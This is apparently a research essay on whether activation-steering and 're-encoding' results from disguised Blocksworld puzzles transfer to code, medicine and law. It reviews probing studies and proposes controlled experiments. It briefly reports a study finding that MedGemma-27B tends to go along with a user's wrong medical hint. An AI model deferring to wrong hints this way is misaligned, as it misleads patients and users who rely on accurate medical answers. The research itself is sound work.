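Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared activations on correct and incorrect programs for the same task. They found a direction that identifies correct programs better than the model's stated confidence does.

How well such a direction transfers depends on the tasks. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) had four models choose the correct program from four candidates. On BigCodeBench, where programs call external libraries, a direction in Mistral-7B built from other BigCodeBench tasks had an accuracy of 73.5%. A direction built the same way from an extended version of MBPP had an accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. But MBPP directions transferred well to HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained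 problems. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best of them scored 79.1%, almost the same as the best direction built from HumanEval.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues suspected that the directions reflected irrelevant differences in style, so they also built directions from pairs that isolated the bug. That didn't help. Even a direction that separated those pairs very accurately could fail to distinguish between the benchmark's own candidates.

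A signal of correctness need not come from checking the program. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes a probe that predicted whether Qwen3-4B's code would be correct before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.88. Adjusting for prompt length lowered this only to 0.84. There was no program to check yet, so the probe was presumably detecting something like the difficulty of the task.

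### New names, and new languages

The effect of renaming depends heavily on whether the new names are neutral or misleading. When Vasson and colleagues gave variables neutral names, their probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) gave 45 short Python functions names or comments that contradicted the code, such as "odd" where the code selects even numbers. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the functions' output. Their accuracy was 39.7 points lower on average than when name and code agreed, and many of their wrong answers were what the misleading word implied.

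That drop is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only examples that produced a conflict in at least one of the models. The two studies also measured different things, the accuracy of a probe in one and the accuracy of the model in the other. Still, an experiment on renaming should separate the results for neutral and misleading names, because an average over both would depend on the proportion of each.

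Abdelsalam and colleagues also used activation patching to trace the conflict. The conflict was strongest at the changed word around layer 2, at a few later tokens around layers 10 and 11, and at the final token around layers 23 to 26. A misleading name can therefore affect other tokens before a researcher corrects the activations at the name.

The most encouraging precedent for steering is *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024), which made small edits to code, such as renaming variables, until a model that had correctly predicted a variable's type (text or number, for instance) got it wrong. Steering could restore the right prediction, and vectors made in Python also worked in TypeScript, and vice versa. However, these vectors steer the model towards the task of predicting types and don't represent the role of one particular function.

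An older result is less encouraging about transfer between programming languages. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small models to predict the next character of Java functions. They simplified the information each attention head uses to decide where to attend, and checked whether the model still made the same predictions. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for repeating a name used earlier. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result is relevant because a renaming experiment measures how models handle repeated names.

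### The renamed-library experiment

The test closest to the Blocksworld study would use a library written for the experiment, so no model could have seen it in training. Suppose the library has eight functions for managing customer records. Here are four of them under different naming schemes.

| What the function does | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a record aside for later | park | whistle | delete | brask |
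| Brings back a record set aside earlier | restore | carve | copy | tolven |
| Combines two records, keeping the newer values | merge | glow | sort | quenst |
| Lists the fields in which two records differ | compare | anchor | save | drimp |

The researcher would write four namings of each of the last three kinds, twelve in all, and use the descriptive naming only to measure how much renaming lowers accuracy. The prompt would contain the full documentation in the chosen names, followed by a request for a program. If accuracy were 60% with descriptive names and 57% with the others, steering could hardly recover more than three points, and the researcher would need harder problems. In Blocksworld, disguising the words lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by about 71 points.

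The researcher would build cross-naming vectors from late in the traces using the method of Kharlapenko and colleagues, with two changes. The researcher should collect activations at the end of each call as well as at the function's name, given Vasson and colleagues' findings. The average for each naming should also exclude that naming, so that its wording can't contribute.

The researcher would then mix the vectors into early parts of new traces, on problems not used to build the vectors. The researcher should use a separate set of problems to choose the layer, strength and position of the intervention. The test should measure whether more programs work, not whether a probe can read the function's role, since Chen and colleagues found that a probe can succeed many layers away from where an intervention affects the output.

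A program would count as correct only if it passed every test in a set that the model never sees. Those tests must be able to detect confusion between functions. To check this, the researcher could swap two of the library's functions in correct solutions and check that the tests fail. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that up to 15% of the tests their models wrote would pass whether one followed the code or the misleading name.

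| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No steering | Whether the vectors help at all |
| Random vectors of equal length | Whether any disturbance helps as much |
| Vectors assigned to the wrong functions | Whether the benefit depends on each function's own role |
| Correct vectors from early in the traces | Whether the encoding improves during reasoning |

The main comparison should be between correct and wrongly assigned vectors. Correct vectors must also outperform no steering, because otherwise the difference might come only from the wrong ones lowering performance.

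The experiment would have to be large. The best average gain in Blocksworld was 1.8 points. If about half the programs work without steering and the two conditions use separate problems, detecting a gain that size 80% of the time would take roughly 12,000 attempts per condition, or 1,000 problems in each of the twelve namings. A gain of three points would need about 370 problems per naming. Running both conditions on the same problems would roughly halve these numbers by Wang's rule, but more problems would be needed if steering tended to help with the same ones under every naming.

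The test should start with QwQ-32B, because using the same model isolates the change of task. Seed-OSS-36B would be a good second model, since it comes from a different base model and its vectors also converged on the block puzzles. The researcher would extract new vectors for it. The two models might solve the problem differently, because *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that language models learn one of two mechanisms for following a series of rearrangements.

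### A result that would count against transfer

The researcher should decide in advance what would count as a failure. I suggest counting the result as a failure if, in both models, renaming lowers performance by at least ten points and the vectors for each function converge across namings, but the 95% interval for the advantage of correct over wrongly assigned vectors lies entirely below 1.8 points.

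This result would be convincing only if the same procedure, with the same number of attempts, did raise accuracy on Blocksworld. If it didn't, the original finding would be in doubt, and the experiment would provide little evidence about transfer. If the vectors never converged, the researcher might have looked in the wrong place.

A simpler check could show whether the intervention is strong enough to affect the model's answers. The researcher would replace the vector for "merge" with the one for "park" at a single call and ask the model what the call returns. If the answer never changed, the model might be relying on the documentation rather than the vector. If correct and wrongly assigned vectors improved the programs equally, steering would be useful, but not because the vectors carry information about what each function does.

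### What success would leave untested

A clear success would extend the finding from four moves in a puzzle to functions inside programs with loops, conditions and many valid solutions. But the list of concepts would come from the library, the rules from the documentation and the definition of success from the tests, whereas in much of software development someone has to work these out first.

For example, a developer choosing an architecture might have to decide whether an online shop should process each order immediately or put it in a queue. The choice depends on how many orders arrive at once, how much a delay would matter and who will maintain the system. No particular word marks this decision in a reasoning trace, so it isn't clear where a researcher would inject a vector. Both designs could pass the same tests, even though one might be much harder to change a year later.

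Programming agents can also run code and read the error messages. A model that can call a function and check its output may depend less on a good internal encoding of that function, so a gain measured without this feedback might shrink in ordinary use.

Testing whether a model can work out what a user wants is even harder. Someone who asks for a program to "remove duplicate customers" may mean customers with the same email address or the same name, and may care which record survives. Hidden tests can check one interpretation only after somebody has chosen it. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted the code's actual behaviour as correct whenever it conflicted with a name or comment, which makes sense when the task is to predict the output. But a developer who finds that a function called `sum_even` adds odd numbers will often conclude that the name is right and the code is wrong.

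## What would a test on medical or legal reasoning require?

A test on code can take exact rules from the programming language and mark the answers with hidden tests. Medicine and law have far fewer exact rules and far fewer answers that can be marked this way. The version of Blocksworld that uses courtroom words tests only vocabulary, so it can't replace a test of legal reasoning.

Two small cases show what a real test would have to deal with.

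A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The most likely diagnosis is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, but a gallbladder problem could also explain the pain.

A by-law reads "No vehicle may enter the park", and a warden fines a man for riding a mobility scooter there. The scooter has wheels and a motor and carries a person, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense. If the council only wanted to keep cars away from children, the by-law arguably doesn't cover the scooter. Another law may require the council to give disabled people access.

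### What could replace the five properties

| Property of Blocksworld | The diagnosis | The by-law | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of concepts | Fails. Diseases overlap, and a patient can have several. | Fails. Either side can raise a new consideration. | A standard catalogue of diseases or of legally relevant facts |
| A recognisable word for each | Often fails. The notes never mention "pre-eclampsia". | Partly holds. "Vehicle" is easy to find, but an argument about purpose may not use that word. | Measurements over whole passages, or at places that experts mark |
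| Complete rules | Fails. Symptoms only make a disease more or less likely. | Fails. The by-law doesn't define "vehicle", and another law may conflict with it. | Invented rules that become less complete from one test to the next |
| Harmless relabelling | Holds only for true synonyms. | Mostly fails. Changing "vehicle" changes the law. | Synonyms in real texts, free renaming in invented ones |
| Automatic check of the answer | Partly holds. Later tests may confirm the disease, but not that the advice was sensible. | Fails. A court can settle the outcome, but not how good each argument was. | Several experts who mark independently |

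A drawback of these replacements is that a catalogue coarse enough to be manageable may merge things a doctor has to tell apart. For example, ICD-9, which hospitals have used to code diagnoses, puts pre-eclampsia in the same chapter as every other complication of pregnancy.

Experts also disagree about the right answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used 60 short cases in which a model has to assess how urgently a patient needs care. Half of them have two acceptable answers, such as seeing a doctor within 48 hours or going to the emergency department. An answer key that allowed only one answer per case would mark some sound advice as wrong.

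### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The pregnancy case comes from the Anthropic study that found rhyme planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the case to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia.

The prompt doesn't contain the word "pre-eclampsia", but features that respond most strongly to that word were active. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for other pre-eclampsia symptoms switched off, and the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders.

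The pre-eclampsia example is in one respect closer to open-ended reasoning than anything in the Blocksworld study, because the model supplied the decisive concept itself. But it involves a different mechanism, since "pre-eclampsia" keeps its usual meaning throughout and the model answers immediately, without a long reasoning trace in which a word could acquire a new meaning.

It is also a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues present it as a single, brief example. In another of their prompts, the patient was a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The answer would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

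### Steering towards the right diagnosis

In *Critique of impure reason* (October 2025), Sim and Chen noted a "surprising lack of studies" on how medical language models reason. Several have appeared since. The largest, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries and eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

They sorted the summaries by main diagnosis into 17 ICD-9 chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each chapter, they built a direction from the features that were more active on its summaries than on the rest. Then they asked the models to name the right chapter for each summary and added the right chapter's direction at the last token of the prompt. The probability of the right answer rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen-family models.

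The six Gemma models gained less than 2 points, and for two of them the 95% interval included zero. In two Gemma models, the chapter direction also did no better than random directions of the same size. The paper's claim that all eleven models use these representations is therefore too strong, though the Qwen result is fairly convincing.

Its four controls are worth copying:

- Shuffle the diagnoses before building the directions. This shows whether the procedure would produce a helpful direction from meaningless groups of patients.
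- Add the direction for a wrong chapter.
- Add a random direction of the same size.
- Add the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct answer letter, to check that the chapter direction isn't just a disguised version of it.

Kharlapenko and colleagues used versions of the wrong-concept and random controls. The other two would suit most steering experiments.

In a more open-ended test, three models each wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 summaries while the researchers steered them towards the correct chapter. This produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred, while steering towards a wrong chapter made the results worse. The gain is about as large as the best average gains in Blocksworld, but it can't be interpreted the same way, because the researchers had to know the right chapter to choose the vector, and they counted a diagnosis as correct if it fell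 in that chapter. Although they argue that a hospital system often knows which department it serves, steering this way resembles giving the model a hint.

In Blocksworld, the vector for "attack" represents only the meaning of a word that the prompt has already explained, and QwQ still has to find the plan. A medical test of the same mechanism should likewise steer with vectors for concepts in the question and require the model to find the answer itself.

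### Clinical information that models hold but may not use

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct dangerous mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose or a harmful drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

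Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output, but they subtract a detection rate from an AUROC, which are different measures. The data also made the probe's task easier. Of the 144 hazardous cases, 132 came from a physician-written set, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A classifier that identified only the set each case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Scoring the probe separately on each set would show how well it distinguishes hazardous from harmless cases without that cue.

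Their controls also justify some caution about steering. In a second model, built to route its computation through named medical concepts, suppressing the concepts linked to a hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common kind. None of 29 steering set-ups improved the model's answers. Erasing the direction the probe found lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions hardly changed it, so the probe's direction seems to overlap with information the model needs.

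The answer format can matter as much as any of these interventions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models the same clinical text and asked for either multiple-choice or free-text answers. Probes identified emergencies from the case description about equally well in both formats, with AUROCs of 0.95 or more. But Gemma 3 4B did 17 points better in free text, and Gemma 3 12B did 10 points better with multiple choice. A steering effect found in one format therefore needs checking in the other.

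Clinical concepts will not all suit the same intervention. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used patching experiments on patient descriptions written by a model and found that patient gender is localised in the model. Race seems to be spread over more layers, and patching a single layer changed it less. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) similarly report that MedGemma-27B's tendency to go along with a user's wrong medical hint is highly distributed. A search for one vector at one layer could miss distributed features like these.

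The most encouraging result concerns models that answer questions about medical images. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that fixing the value of a single feature made answers change 31% less often when the question was reworded, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. It also warns that some models give stable answers because they ignore the image. A test that rewords case histories should therefore also change the medical facts and check that the answer changes when it should.

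### The legal evidence is thin

So far, very little published work examines the internals of models doing legal tasks. The two most relevant studies use short passages and multiple-choice questions, and neither traces a legal argument.

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, started from a catalogue of 26 factors that matter in American trade-secret cases, such as whether the owner took no security measures or whether the information could be learned by reverse engineering. They had a language model write almost 7,000 short passages illustrating these factors. Probes on three small models recognised every factor almost perfectly.

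A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did almost as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected little more than wording. For example, three of the four passages printed to illustrate missing security measures mention a shared drive. Unlike these passages, real cases also combine several factors and contain disputed facts.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single feature for both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". A court may treat these very differently. Zhang and Ashley didn't alter any activations, so it is unknown whether the model confuses the two in its answers.

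In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied seven models on seven tests, including three multiple-choice tests of law. For each model and test, they found the 0.5% of neurons that contributed most to correct answers. When they switched off the neurons for a legal test, accuracy on that test fell to nearly zero in most cases. Guessing would have scored higher, so many of the models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

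The comparison scores are also erratic. Switching off random neurons raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 29% to 52% on the Chinese legal test, and Qwen3-8B's from 14% to 44% on the Swiss one. Random damage is unlikely to improve legal knowledge, so the original scores were probably low partly because of how the models formatted their answers.

In three of the models, switching off the neurons for one legal test tended, though weakly, to reduce performance on the other two. The tests might share a legal component, but the shared part may have more to do with answering long questions, because in four models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medical exams and everyday physical reasoning. Onami and colleagues left out written legal answers because researchers haven't agreed on how to grade them. Any test of legal argument would have to solve that problem.

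### Invented diseases and invented statutes

A test on medical or legal reasoning can use an invented domain, so that the model can't rely on remembered facts and has to use the rules in the prompt. Mystery Blocksworld does this for planning. Each such design also removes something that real medical or legal practice depends on.

| Design | What it isolates | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases or organs | Applying medical rules that the model has just read | Background knowledge, and usually missing or unreliable evidence |
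| Brand names of drugs swapped for generic names | Recognising a drug under another name | Little from the case, but the model has no new meaning to learn |
| Drugs with made-up names and a description | Using the description instead of memory | Everything about the drug that the description leaves out |
| Synthetic statutes with made-up terms | Applying definitions and exceptions | The ordinary meanings, purposes and past rulings behind most disputes |

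Invented content doesn't guarantee that a test measures reasoning. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite 2025 work by Griot and colleagues in which models outscored physicians on multiple-choice questions about fictional medicine by exploiting shallow cues. A simple safeguard is to give models the same questions without the invented rules. If accuracy stays well above chance, the questions contain cues to their answers.

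A synthetic version of the park by-law might read, "No dravit may enter a solane, unless it is morn." The prompt would define a dravit as any wheeled device with a motor, a solane as land open to the public, and morn as needed because of a disability. Under these definitions, the mobility scooter is plainly allowed, and a program can check the answer. A researcher can rename all three terms as often as they like and average the vectors, as in Blocksworld.

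But the definitions also remove the dispute, because "dravit" has no ordinary meaning to argue about. If the researcher deletes the definition, people can argue about the word again and the program can no longer settle every case. The researcher can therefore add vagueness gradually and see where an effect disappears.

### Four steps for medicine

A researcher could move from invented rules to real cases in four steps, each removing more of the properties that made Blocksworld convenient. If steering works at one step and fails at the next, the researcher should first check whether the properties that changed between them explain the failure. QwQ-32B is again the natural model to start with, and as in the renamed-library experiment, the researcher should begin by confirming that the procedure works on Blocksworld.

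| Step | Measurement | Control | Result that would count against transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented diseases with exact rules | Share of correct diagnoses, checked by a program | Vectors assigned to the wrong signs | Renaming lowers accuracy and the vectors converge, but correct vectors help no more than wrong ones |
| 2. Invented diseases with uncertain signs | Distance between the model's stated probability and the calculated one | Wrong vectors, and cases in which a typical sign is misleading | Correct vectors bring the estimates no closer to the calculated values than wrong ones do |
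| 3. Real case histories with an agreed diagnosis | Share of correct free-text diagnoses, across several wordings | Vectors for other findings, and the correct vectors with the diagnosis removed | The gain disappears once the vectors no longer contain the diagnosis |
| 4. Real cases on which experts may differ | Blind scores from several doctors | Unsteered answers, and wrongly steered answers of similar length | Doctors score correctly and wrongly steered answers alike |

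The uncertain signs in the second step don't prevent automatic marking. Suppose that every patient at an imaginary clinic has one of two invented diseases. Velmora accounts for 20% of them and trask for 80%. A grey rash appears in 90% of patients with velmora and 30% of those with trask. For a patient with the rash, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(velmora | rash) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

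Trask is still more likely, although the rash is more typical of velmora. A vector that merely strengthened the link between the rash and velmora would push the model's estimate for velmora above 43%. That would look like an improvement if the researcher tested only patients who have velmora, so the test also needs patients who have trask.

The meaning of re-encoding is less obvious in real case histories. It might mean that the model first represents a pregnant woman's abdominal pain as a gallbladder symptom and later, after processing her blood pressure, as a sign of pre-eclampsia. A researcher could extract the vector for "pain" late in successful traces and add it early in new traces about similar patients.

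Such a vector might simply contain the diagnosis, which would repeat the problem of steering towards the right chapter. To check, the researcher could estimate a direction *d* for pre-eclampsia, of length 1, and remove it from the vector *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *d*) *d*

If *v* helps and *v*′ doesn't, *v* probably helped by supplying the answer. If *v*′ still helps, that is better evidence for re-encoding, although traces of the diagnosis may remain in other directions.

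For the final step, doctors have already graded a model's reasoning blind. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses* describes an evaluation of Dr. CaBot, an AI agent for difficult diagnoses, in which five internal-medicine doctors rated its reasoning above that of human physicians. The graders correctly identified whether the author was human or AI only 26% of the time. Blind grading is therefore practical, but graders could also reward a model's fluent writing, so they should score the diagnosis separately from the explanation.

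Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether a model's activations could predict such judgments. An orthopaedic resident and a medical student made 228 blind comparisons between answers that Qwen3.5-27B had written under different assigned roles. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer for which the relevant chapter direction had been more active while the model wrote it. The prediction was right 56% of the time overall, which is compatible with chance, and 76% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in activation.

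Only one of the three pairings of roles gave a significant result by itself. It compared answers written with no role against answers written in the role of the wrong specialist, and the wrong role might have lowered both the activation and the quality of the answer. The researchers also only observed the activations here, so the result doesn't show that raising them would produce better answers.

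Expert grading is too expensive for detecting small effects. If doctors preferred correctly steered answers in 55% of pairs instead of 50%, detecting this 80% of the time would take about 780 independent pairs, not counting ties. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 190. Unless the study were very large, it would probably miss an effect the size of the Blocksworld gains, so finding no effect at this step would be weak evidence against transfer.

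### Four steps for law

| Step | Measurement | Control | Result that would count against transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented statute with every term defined | Share of correct rulings, checked by a program | Vectors assigned to the wrong terms | Renaming lowers accuracy and the vectors converge, but correct vectors help no more than wrong ones |
| 2. Invented statute with one undefined term and some past rulings | Share of correct rulings in cases that the past rulings settle | Wrong vectors, and the same cases with the past rulings reversed | Steering favours the same outcome whichever way the past rulings went |
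| 3. Real legal texts with one fact changed | Whether the conclusion changes when it should, and only then | Wrong vectors, and edits of similar length that have no legal significance | Correct vectors make the model no better than wrong ones at telling relevant edits from irrelevant ones |
| 4. Real disputes, argued for both sides | Blind scores from several lawyers for each argument | Unsteered arguments, and wrongly steered ones for the same side | Steering changes which side the model favours, but the arguments get no better |

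Past rulings can settle some cases even when nobody has defined a legal term. Suppose a court allowed a powered wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles, because it was slow and its user needed it, despite its motor. A consistent court must also allow a slow wheelchair without a motor if its user needs it, because the case for it is even stronger. The ruling doesn't settle whether a fast scooter is allowed, because its speed weakens the case for it. A program can identify the settled cases by comparing lists of facts. The researcher would score only those cases, and write them in made-up terms so that the model can't rely on what it knows about wheelchairs.

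For the third step, Zhang and Ashley suggest suitable pairs of texts. In one version of a trade-secret case, the owner protects the information, and in the other, somebody else takes the same precautions. Almost all the words stay the same, but the legal position changes. Another pair could contrast information a competitor *could* have reverse-engineered with information the competitor *did* reverse-engineer.

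The fourth step should use the mobility scooter case. One lawyer might argue from the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", another from the purpose of the by-law, and a third from the duty to give disabled people access. The model should argue both sides, because predicting the court's decision wouldn't show that it can construct these arguments. Graders should mark each argument regardless of which side they think should win, since a losing argument may still be good.

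Lawyers will disagree about the marks, but averaging over several of them helps. If the marks of any two graders have a correlation of *r*, the average marks of two separate panels of *k* graders have an expected correlation of

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

With *r* = 0.4, the average scores of two panels of five would correlate at 2.0/2.6, or about 0.77. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of a bias that the whole panel shares, such as a preference for longer answers.

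Steering is difficult in this step because a disputed term has no single correct encoding. Late in a trace that argues for the fine, "vehicle" may have come to mean anything with wheels and a motor, while in a trace that argues against the fine, it may have come to mean something that endangers people in a park. A researcher would need a separate vector for each reading and would have to test each one while the model argues the matching side. The wrongly steered arguments would use the opposing side's vector. The matching vectors would also have to beat no steering, as in the renamed-library experiment.

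## How much should a narrow positive result change a researcher's mind?

Nobody has yet tested re-encoding this way in code, medicine or law. For now, the evidence on whether it helps reasoning models in general is one positive result, from one model on block puzzles.

### What one model and one puzzle can prove

Psychologists argued about this long before language models existed. Critics often dismissed laboratory experiments because the subjects were unusual or the setting was artificial. Mook replied in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experimenters wanted to show that something *can* happen, even if it rarely does, or to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. He argued that these experimenters never meant to generalise their results to everyday life.

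One case is enough to show that something can happen. The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a network trained to predict the next token can prepare a word several tokens ahead, no matter how many other models improvise their rhymes. Similarly, QwQ-32B's base model shows that a model doesn't need reasoning training to re-encode "attack" as a puzzle move.

But researchers may already have known that representations can change like this. Park and colleagues had shown that words take on new representations in context, so the convergence in Blocksworld mostly extends that finding to long reasoning traces. The claim that the change improves planning is more surprising, but the evidence for it is statistically weak. A result from one model can show that an effect exists only if the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

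Whether external validity matters also depends on what researchers use the experiment for. According to *Promises and Perils of Experimentation*, it matters when they are looking for phenomena, developing theories or advising policymakers, but not when they are testing a theory. Kharlapenko and colleagues test whether QwQ re-encodes the words, and Mook's argument applies to that test. But they also present re-encoding as one of the factors behind the performance of reasoning models, and that claim does need to hold outside the puzzles.

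*Promises and Perils of Experimentation* also describes the mutual-internal-validity problem. Researchers build a theory from what they see in the laboratory, use it to design their next experiments, and eventually have a theory that explains little except those experiments. This could easily happen with re-encoding if researchers used disguised puzzles in every follow-up because the effect is easiest to see in them.

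Mook also argued that an artificial setting can sometimes make a generalisation stronger, which favours the Blocksworld study. If QwQ can re-encode "attack" as picking up a block, despite the word's usual meaning, then adjusting "delivery" to a contract's definition should be easier, because that definition stays close to the ordinary meaning. This is a reasonable argument that re-encoding occurs in contracts, but it gives little reason to think that re-encoding *helps* there, since a model that kept the ordinary meaning of "delivery" would make fewer mistakes than one that kept the ordinary meaning of "attack".

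Narrow studies can also test methods. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that random vectors help at early layers and that wrongly assigned vectors seem to help at late ones. Anyone who steers a model on any task has a reason to include both controls, even if re-encoding matters only in Blocksworld.

Narrow positive results can also suggest hypotheses, but these are useful only if they are more likely to be right than a guess. The Blocksworld study suggests looking for a concept's new encoding at the word itself, but Vasson and colleagues found that this was a poor place to look for the roles of variables in code.

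### Worms, flies and rats

Biologists have relied on convenient species for over a century. According to *Keeping neurons in shape with fats*, the molecular biologist Jacques Monod said, "What is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant". *Model organisms contribute to diagnosis and discovery in the undiagnosed diseases network* lists Nobel prizes for work on programmed cell death and RNA interference in worms and on the daily body clock in flies, all of which taught biologists something about humans.

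However, a list of prizes leaves out the findings that didn't carry over. Athéa and Heck (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* that common ancestry makes a generalisation plausible in advance but never guarantees it. One of their examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison that researchers tested in rodents to see whether it could cause cancer. Mice have an extra way of detoxifying it that humans lack, so rats are a better guide than mice to its effects on humans.

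Biologists can't reliably predict which findings will hold in other organisms. Even a basic molecular part can do different jobs in different species. A gene for an important protein at animal synapses has a close relative in a single-celled organism, but there the protein sits in the nucleus and does something unrelated. Some findings about obesity, on the other hand, extend even to worms. Blocking the worm versions of genes linked to human obesity stops worms that eat too much fructose from getting fat. Athéa and Heck conclude that researchers can judge a finding's scope better afterwards, by comparing several organisms, than in advance.

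The analogy with language models is weaker in that separately trained models have no common ancestor, but stronger in that they share a general design and much of their training text. They are more like two species adapting to the same environment. Octopuses and humans, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately, and the two kinds of eye do the same job with different wiring. This fits the finding by Barez and colleagues that there is better evidence for shared algorithms in separate models than for shared encodings.

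However, biologists often extrapolate because they can't run the direct experiment, such as feeding people aflatoxin. A researcher who wants to know whether Seed-OSS-36B uses its action vectors can download the model and steer it. So the success of model organisms is a good reason to start with QwQ, but not to study it alone.

Athéa and Heck describe comparative process tracing, a method of extrapolation that would suit interpretability. Researchers work out the causal pathway in the organism they can study, then check the points where the target is most likely to differ. For re-encoding, the pathway has at least two parts: the model forms a vector for the action, and later layers use it. Four other models form such vectors. The rhyme studies suggest that models differ more in which representations they use than in which they contain, so the later layers' use of the vector is the part to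 check.

### Why a narrow success may mislead

Researchers choose tasks on which they expect to find something. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that the field's narrow scope may lead to "cherry-picked" achievements. One defence of this practice is that every science begins with the cases it can handle, and that choosing a convenient task does no harm if its convenience is unrelated to the result.

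In Blocksworld, four action words recur throughout a long trace, always in the same role. This repetition lets a researcher average their activations, and it may also make a stable encoding useful to the model. In a legal argument where a term appears six times, each time in a slightly different sense, looking back at the definition might work better than a stable encoding. A researcher could test this by comparing planning puzzles with 4, 16 and 64 actions. If the vectors converged less and steering helped less as the number of actions grew, the Blocksworld result would be a poor guide to anything larger.

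A related worry is that the mechanism exists only because the task is small. This is a serious objection to studies of tiny networks trained on a single puzzle, since training may fit the whole network to that puzzle. It is less serious for QwQ, whose developers trained it for general use and whose base model also re-encodes the words. But QwQ uses the same components for many purposes. On a wider range of texts, processes that stay inactive in Blocksworld may change what the action vectors do, and more data from block puzzles would not reveal this.

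How much a positive result should change a researcher's mind also depends on which results get published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of 152 standard psychology papers with 71 registered reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. Results were positive in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. The gap may partly arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

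Parts of machine learning have a similar problem. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) randomly sampled papers that use machine learning to solve the kind of equations that describe fluid flow. Of the 232 abstracts that reported good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones.

These figures come from other fields, and interpretability researchers do publish some failures. Nwadike and colleagues, Liu and Jacopin all reported interventions that didn't work, and Kharlapenko and colleagues published the shuffled-vector result that fits their account badly. But a reader can't know on how many puzzles somebody looked for re-encoding, found none and didn't report it.

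### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much these considerations matter. Take the general claim that re-encoding improves accuracy in most reasoning models on most tasks that give words new roles. For a result *R*,

*P*(claim | *R*) = *P*(*R* | claim) · *P*(claim) / [ *P*(*R* | claim) · *P*(claim) + *P*(*R* | no claim) · *P*(no claim) ],

where "no claim" means that the general claim is false. All the numbers below are invented.

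Suppose a researcher starts out 30% confident in the claim. If it is true, the chance that re-encoding helps QwQ on block puzzles is 0.8, since even a general rule has exceptions. If it is false, the chance is still 0.4, because re-encoding might help on block puzzles and hardly anywhere else. A positive result then gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%.

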